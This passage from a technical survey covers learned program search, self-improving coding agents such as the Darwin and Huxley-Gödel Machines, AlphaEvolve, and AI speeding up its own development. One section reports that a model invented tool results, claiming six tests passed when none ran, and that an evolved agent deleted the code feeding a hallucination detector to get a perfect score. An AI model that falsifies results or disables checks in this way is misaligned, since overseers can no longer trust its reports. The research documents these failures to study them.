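With $\beta = 0.8$, their figure for natural language, and $T = 10{,}000$, the first term is about 1,585 bits. Training on a billion tokens falls 127 bits short of this maximum, and training on a trillion falls 32 bits short. These numbers only illustrate the formula, because the law doesn't fix the constant of proportionality. The derivation also assumes that solutions share information with training data as passages of text do, and that training extracts all of that information.

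More computing power can reduce what a solver needs to learn. If an untrained search takes $2^{60}$ steps and the limit is $2^{20}$, training has to shorten the search by a factor of $2^{40}$, or 40 bits. If the limit rises to $2^{50}$, 10 bits are enough. Achille and Soatto use the term "savant" regime for the extreme case in which brute force solves everything. They therefore recommend measuring success per unit of computing time instead of accuracy alone.

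### Which guarantees survive

Learning doesn't affect the correctness of the answers, since the search still tests each one. The $d/\pi$ bound holds for every policy, but the size of the bound depends on the policy, and none of these theorems guarantees that a policy trained on one set of problems will do well on another.

Guiding the search with a trained model makes it easier to lose Levin's guarantee that the search is at most a constant factor slower than any program. The model may assign a probability of almost zero to a necessary step. Its probabilities also depend on the problem, so the factor $1/P$ for the same program can vary between inputs, while Levin's factor of $2^l$ for a program of length $l$ is fixed.

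One remedy is to mix the learned policy with a fixed one. Orseau and colleagues show that if each gets half the weight, the bound is at most twice that of the better policy. Similarly, mixing a language model with the prior $2^{-l}$ would preserve Levin's guarantee to within a factor of 2, though that guarantee already has an enormous constant.

Another remedy is to mix a little uniform noise into the network's action probabilities at every step. With four actions and 1% noise, every action has a probability of at least 0.0025. If the network gives one necessary move a probability of one in a million, the noise makes the bound about 2,500 times smaller. Over 40 moves that the network predicts well, it makes the bound at most about 1.5 times larger. In the Sokoban experiment, the noise reduced the total from 6.6 million expansions to 5.0 million.

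Neither remedy helps when the solution is too long to search for move by move. The Towers of Hanoi with 30 disks takes over a billion moves. Even if a policy gives each correct move a probability of 99.9%, the whole solution has a probability of about $10^{-466{,}000}$. OOPS solved the same puzzle with a program of ten instructions, so a learned policy for such problems has to choose a program's instructions rather than individual moves.

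## Coding agents that improve themselves by testing

A Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite of its own code is useful before making it, and nobody has built one that finds such proofs. Several recent coding agents test their rewrites instead. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. Since the tools are also code, the agent can edit them too.

### The success-story algorithm

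Schmidhuber used tests in place of proofs several years before he proposed the Gödel machine. The success-story algorithm, which he and colleagues combined with Adaptive Levin Search in 1997, lets a learner change its own policy at any time. Before each change, the algorithm saves the old values on a stack. At certain checkpoints, it records the time and the total reward so far and checks whether earlier changes have helped.

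Let $R(t)$ be the total reward up to time $t$, and let $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_V$ be the earlier checkpoints still on the stack. After each examination, the following must hold:

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}.$$

The average reward since each checkpoint has to be higher than the average since the previous checkpoint. If the latest checkpoint fails this test, the learner restores the policy it had at that checkpoint, removes the checkpoint and tests the one before it.

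Suppose a learner has earned 100 units in 100 hours and changed its policy at hours 40 and 80. It had earned 25 units by hour 40 and 80 by hour 80. It has averaged 1.25 units an hour since hour 40 but only 1 since hour 80, so it undoes the later change. It keeps the earlier change because 1.25 is higher than its lifetime average of 1.

All time counts in the denominators, including time spent on learning, so a change that leads to long calculations has to bring enough improvement to make up for the time they take. An early change also gets credit for whatever later changes achieve, which matters if its main benefit is making those later changes possible.

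In one experiment, the learner had to reach up to seven goals in a maze repeatedly, with harder goals added over time. Adaptive Levin Search alone took 1.82 million steps for all 40 rounds. Adding the success-story algorithm cut this to 0.87 million. Plain universal search needed 27.8 million steps to find all seven goals once.

Undoing changes helped the learner move from the fifth goal to the sixth. The shortest program that reached the fifth goal ended by walking to a wall and turning right, and the learner raised the probabilities of those instructions. The best program for the sixth goal needed a jump instruction in the same place, which was now improbable. As the search continued without reward, the average reward fell, and the algorithm undid recent changes until jumps became likely again. By the end, only 63 changes were still in force, compared with 996 when nothing was undone.

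A second experiment was closer to self-rewriting code, because the policy included the instructions for changing it. The learner worked through four easier functions before it had to compute $(x+y-z)^8$. Random search would have needed about $10^{17}$ trials, while the learner needed about $10^8$. It modified itself about 500,000 times, and about 200 of those modifications remained in place.

The algorithm shares the Gödel machine's aim of earning reward quickly over a single life, but it offers no assurance about the future and only assumes that a change that has worked so far will keep working. Each change also gets just one trial, because the learner can't repeat the same period without it. If the tasks get easier after a useless change, the learner keeps the change. Schmidhuber and colleagues add that they can say nothing general about how fast the learner will improve.

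### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of testing to coding agents. They argue that most changes to such an agent cannot, in practice, be proven beneficial. For example, a new tool for running tests may help one language model and confuse another, and no axioms describe the difference.

The first agent was deliberately simple. It consisted of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands, and a file-editing tool that could only overwrite whole files. The system rewrites the Python code around the model, including the tools, prompts and order of work, but leaves the model unchanged.

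Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds, each of which produces one new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and describes it as if for a software engineer.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code. The result is the child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the best agents then get another 140.
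5. Every child that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The first benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix real bugs in open-source Python software and hidden tests check the result. The second was Polyglot, a set of shorter exercises in several programming languages.

To choose a parent, the system gives each agent a weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n},$$

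where $\alpha$ is the fraction of tasks it solved and $n$ is the number of its children that can edit code. The system picks agents with probability proportional to $w$. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent.

The archive is the main difference from the success-story algorithm. A learner that cannot restart can follow only one line of development and has to undo changes that make it worse. A benchmark can be rerun from the start, so the system can keep many lines open at once. This helped on SWE-bench, where two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents.

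### What the scores show

The best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38%. The tools the system wrote included an editor that can replace a single passage and a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and uses a language model to choose the best.

The Polyglot figures come from 50 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same two agents on the whole benchmark, the improvement was from 14.2% to 30.7%. A drop like this is expected, because the winner among dozens of agents owes its score partly to luck on the tasks used to choose it, and that luck doesn't carry over to new tasks.

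Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system with one part removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always picks the highest-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always changes the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The paper concludes that self-improvement and the archive are both essential. The evidence for the archive is strong, since there was almost no progress without it, but the evidence for self-improvement is weaker. When the original agent made all the changes and was never replaced by an improved version, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the gain therefore came from trying many changes and keeping a record of them, not from agents getting better at changing themselves. A run of the full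 system cost about \$22,000 and took two weeks, while a run with the original agent as editor cost about \$10,000.

The improvements can also carry over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini did hardly better than the first agent when used with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 36.8%, compared with 35.6% for the first agent. Much of what the system found on Polyglot may have been a way around weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

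The benchmark score measures only how many tasks an agent solves, not how much time or money it uses. Zhang and colleagues note that the better agents tend to cost more to run, as would be expected if they make several attempts at each task. Unlike the Gödel machine's utility function, the score therefore doesn't measure whether an improvement is worth the extra resources. The Darwin Gödel Machine accounts for computing time only by limiting how long each run may take.

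The system also lacks part of the Gödel machine's self-reference, because its agents can rewrite their own code but not the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues left these fixed because improving them might take exponentially more computation.

### A perfect score for an unsolved problem

Zhang and colleagues also used the system on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes stopped using its tools and wrote made-up tool calls and results instead. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, although it hadn't run any.

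To detect this, the agent's code added special markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, 1 for avoiding such imitations and 1 for using tools in every call to the model.

After 150 rounds, one agent had scored 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting invented results from the text. Another had scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had been told to leave the markers alone but removed the code that wrote them, so the detector found nothing even though the model was still inventing tool results.

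The agents couldn't read the detector's code in this experiment. Zhang and colleagues report that such cheating was more frequent when the agents could. A Gödel machine can also have this problem, because it too maximises whatever its utility function rewards. But a proof at least has to cover everything the axioms state about the consequences of a rewrite, not only what a test would measure.

Some of the tests in SWE-bench are faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. In September 2026 the research institute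 Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

Tests that reject correct solutions can't explain a rise from 20% to 50%, since the first agent faced them too. But they make agents harder to compare and can reward an agent for guessing what a test's author had in mind. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 saw the hidden tests when it proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues read logs and code changes and found no agent with memorised answers. They also thought models had probably trained on SWE-bench, which is one reason they included the less widely used Polyglot.

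### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that is good at fixing software isn't necessarily good at producing better agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that the two skills go together, because changing an agent is itself a programming task. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between an agent's own score and the later success of its descendants.

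They judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Let $C(a)$ be the clade of agent $a$ when the search ends, and $U(a')$ the fraction of tasks that agent $a'$ solves. If the system always picks the truly best agent at the end, the clade metaproductivity of $a$ is

$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = E\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right],$$

the expected score of the best agent that will come from $a$, including $a$ itself.

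No one can know this number in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by dividing the number of tests the whole clade has passed so far by the number it has taken.

Suppose agent $A$ passed 30 of 60 tests, and its two children passed 12 of 60 each. Agent $B$ passed 24, but its two children passed 33 each. The estimate is $54/180 = 30\%$ for $A$ and $90/180 = 50\%$ for $B$. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses only the parents' own scores, so it would give $A$ nearly twice the weight of $B$, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine favours $B$.

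The system chooses agents partly by chance so that it doesn't rule out those with few tests too early. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from the plausible range given the clade's record, then picks the agent with the highest draw. A clade with a short record has a wide range, so it sometimes produces the highest draw. As the search continues, the system narrows the ranges and concentrates on the leading agents.

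The Huxley-Gödel Machine also decides separately whether to create another agent or test an existing one, and it tests agents one task at a time. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new agent a whole batch of tests, so an agent that has failed nine tasks in a row may still get the tenth while a more promising one waits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine creates a new agent only when $N^{\alpha}$ is at least the number of agents so far, where $N$ is the number of tests and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it needs 100 tests before it creates an eleventh agent.

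At the end, the system chooses the agent with the highest cautious estimate of its success rate, which reduces the effect of lucky streaks. For an agent that passed all three of its tests, this estimate is 32%, meaning there is a 1% chance that the true rate is lower. For an agent that passed 60 of 100 tests, the estimate is about 49%, so the system would choose the second agent.

### How close this comes to a Gödel machine

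Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true values of CMP could implement the Gödel machine. The theorem depends on four assumptions:

- Only the final agent's score matters, and there is no reward along the way.
- Trials are repeatable, so the expected result of a test doesn't depend on when it takes place or what came before.
- The Gödel machine's proofs cost nothing.
- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of a fixed budget, and nothing else takes up any of it.

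Under these conditions, the Gödel machine only has to decide whether to replace a parent with its child, given the remaining budget. The right decision depends on which of them will lead to the better final agent, and CMP provides this information.

The assumptions remove most of the original problem's difficulty, which came from the machine having only one lifetime and having to use part of it to search for proofs. Speed also no longer matters, because if every modification is counted as using the same amount of resources, a faster agent has no advantage over a slower one with the same scores.

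The theorem also concerns true CMP values, and nothing limits the error of the estimates. CMP is the expected score of the *best* future agent, while the estimate is an average over past tests. Suppose one of an agent's ten children solves 70% of tasks and the other nine solve 20%. If all ten are tested equally, their average is 25%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces the gap by testing successful agents more often. If the best child gets 100 tests and the others get ten each, the average rises to 46%, still well below 70%.

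In experiments, the estimate predicted an agent's long-term success better than the agent's own score did. On SWE-bench Verified, the system reached 56.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent scored 50% and 53.3%, not necessarily in that order. The system also used less than half the computing time of its rival. If the test had 60 tasks, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's second stage, the margin was only two to four tasks, so the saving in time is the more convincing result.

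Wang and colleagues then ran their best agent with a stronger model, GPT-5, on SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of tasks from the same source. It did as well as the best officially checked agents designed by people. This is good evidence that automatic search can match human engineers at building tools around a language model. In both cases, most of the ability comes from the model, which the search doesn't change.

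### AlphaEvolve

Testing works best when the test measures exactly what the user wants. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Google DeepMind system of the same name for problems of this kind. The system searches for better programs for a task that the user defines and doesn't rewrite itself, so it is closer to universal search with a learned prior than to the Gödel machine.

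The user supplies a first program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly takes a program from its database, shows it to a language model along with other successful programs and their scores, and prompts it for an improvement. Each time, the model outputs passages to replace and the new code for them. AlphaEvolve makes the replacements, runs the evaluator and saves promising results in the database.

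The system uses two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash is faster and proposes many ideas, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro proposes fewer but better ones. To save time, the system runs easy tests first and gives harder ones only to candidates that do well. Testing a single candidate can be worthwhile even if it takes about 100 hours of computing, because the system needs only thousands of proposals. Its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions and could change no more than about 20 lines of code.

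When the answer is a mathematical object rather than a program, AlphaEvolve can develop a program that constructs the object or one that searches for it within a time limit. Novikov and colleagues suspect, as Levin complexity also suggests, that direct construction is better for highly symmetric objects, since the programs that construct them tend to be short.

The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. Strassen's algorithm takes 7 instead of 8 for 2×2 matrices, and applying it twice gives $7 \times 7 = 49$ for 4×4. AlphaEvolve's method was the first improvement on 49 for complex matrices in 56 years.

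Using the method repeatedly on larger matrices lowers the exponent from 2.81 to about 2.79. This is still far above the 9/4 that OpenAI proved in 2026, but AlphaEvolve's result is an explicit procedure for small matrices, without the enormous constants that come with the best exponents. It can also be verified by algebra, without relying on the language model that proposed it.

AlphaEvolve improved the best known matrix multiplication method for 14 matrix sizes or types. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

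Like universal search, AlphaEvolve requires every candidate program to pass a test. It lacks Levin's guarantee because it gives no program a fixed share of the time.

It also depends on someone writing a good evaluator, which rules out problems that need manual experiments. Even in mathematics, writing the evaluator can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months with AlphaEvolve discovering constraints they hadn't thought to state and finding scores that led to valid solutions. Levin's theory assumes the checker already exists, but these experts had to develop theirs by trial and error.

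### Successors in 2026

Hyperagents, a 2026 system cited in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), lets agents change the procedure they use to modify themselves. This restores some of the self-reference that the Darwin Gödel Machine gave up, though still without proofs. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent develops its tools while working on a task, so it needs no separate period of evolution beforehand. In August 2026, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continued the series named after biologists with a method called comparative evolution.

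AlphaEvolve has open-source counterparts. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. It can use models that anyone can download, so other researchers can repeat the search and check how much of the success depends on Google's models. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies Google's system to fully homomorphic encryption, a slow form of encryption that allows calculations on data without decrypting them.

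### Speeding up the development of AI

A system that improves the software used to train its own models could start a feedback loop in which each model helps produce the next one sooner. AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models, has made one small improvement of this kind. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training, which made one important routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

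We can infer from these figures that the routine took up only about 5% of the training time, so AlphaEvolve could not have saved more than that by speeding it up. If every new generation of models found another 1% to save, it would take 69 generations to halve the training time. A loop like this speeds up noticeably only if the savings are much larger or come from many parts of the process at once.

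AlphaEvolve also made another widely used routine, FlashAttention, up to 32.5% faster. Google Cloud says that a better way of scheduling tasks, found by AlphaEvolve, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Google DeepMind says that work on routines like FlashAttention now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. This time saving may matter more than the 1%, since it frees engineers for other parts of the process.

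In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but it found no sustained doubling in the pace of development. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they are not an independent measurement.

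AI can do a large share of the work on a project and still speed it up only modestly. Suppose writing code takes 30% of a project's time, and the rest goes into running experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 73% as long as before. To finish in half the time, the developers would also have to speed up the experiments or run fewer of them.
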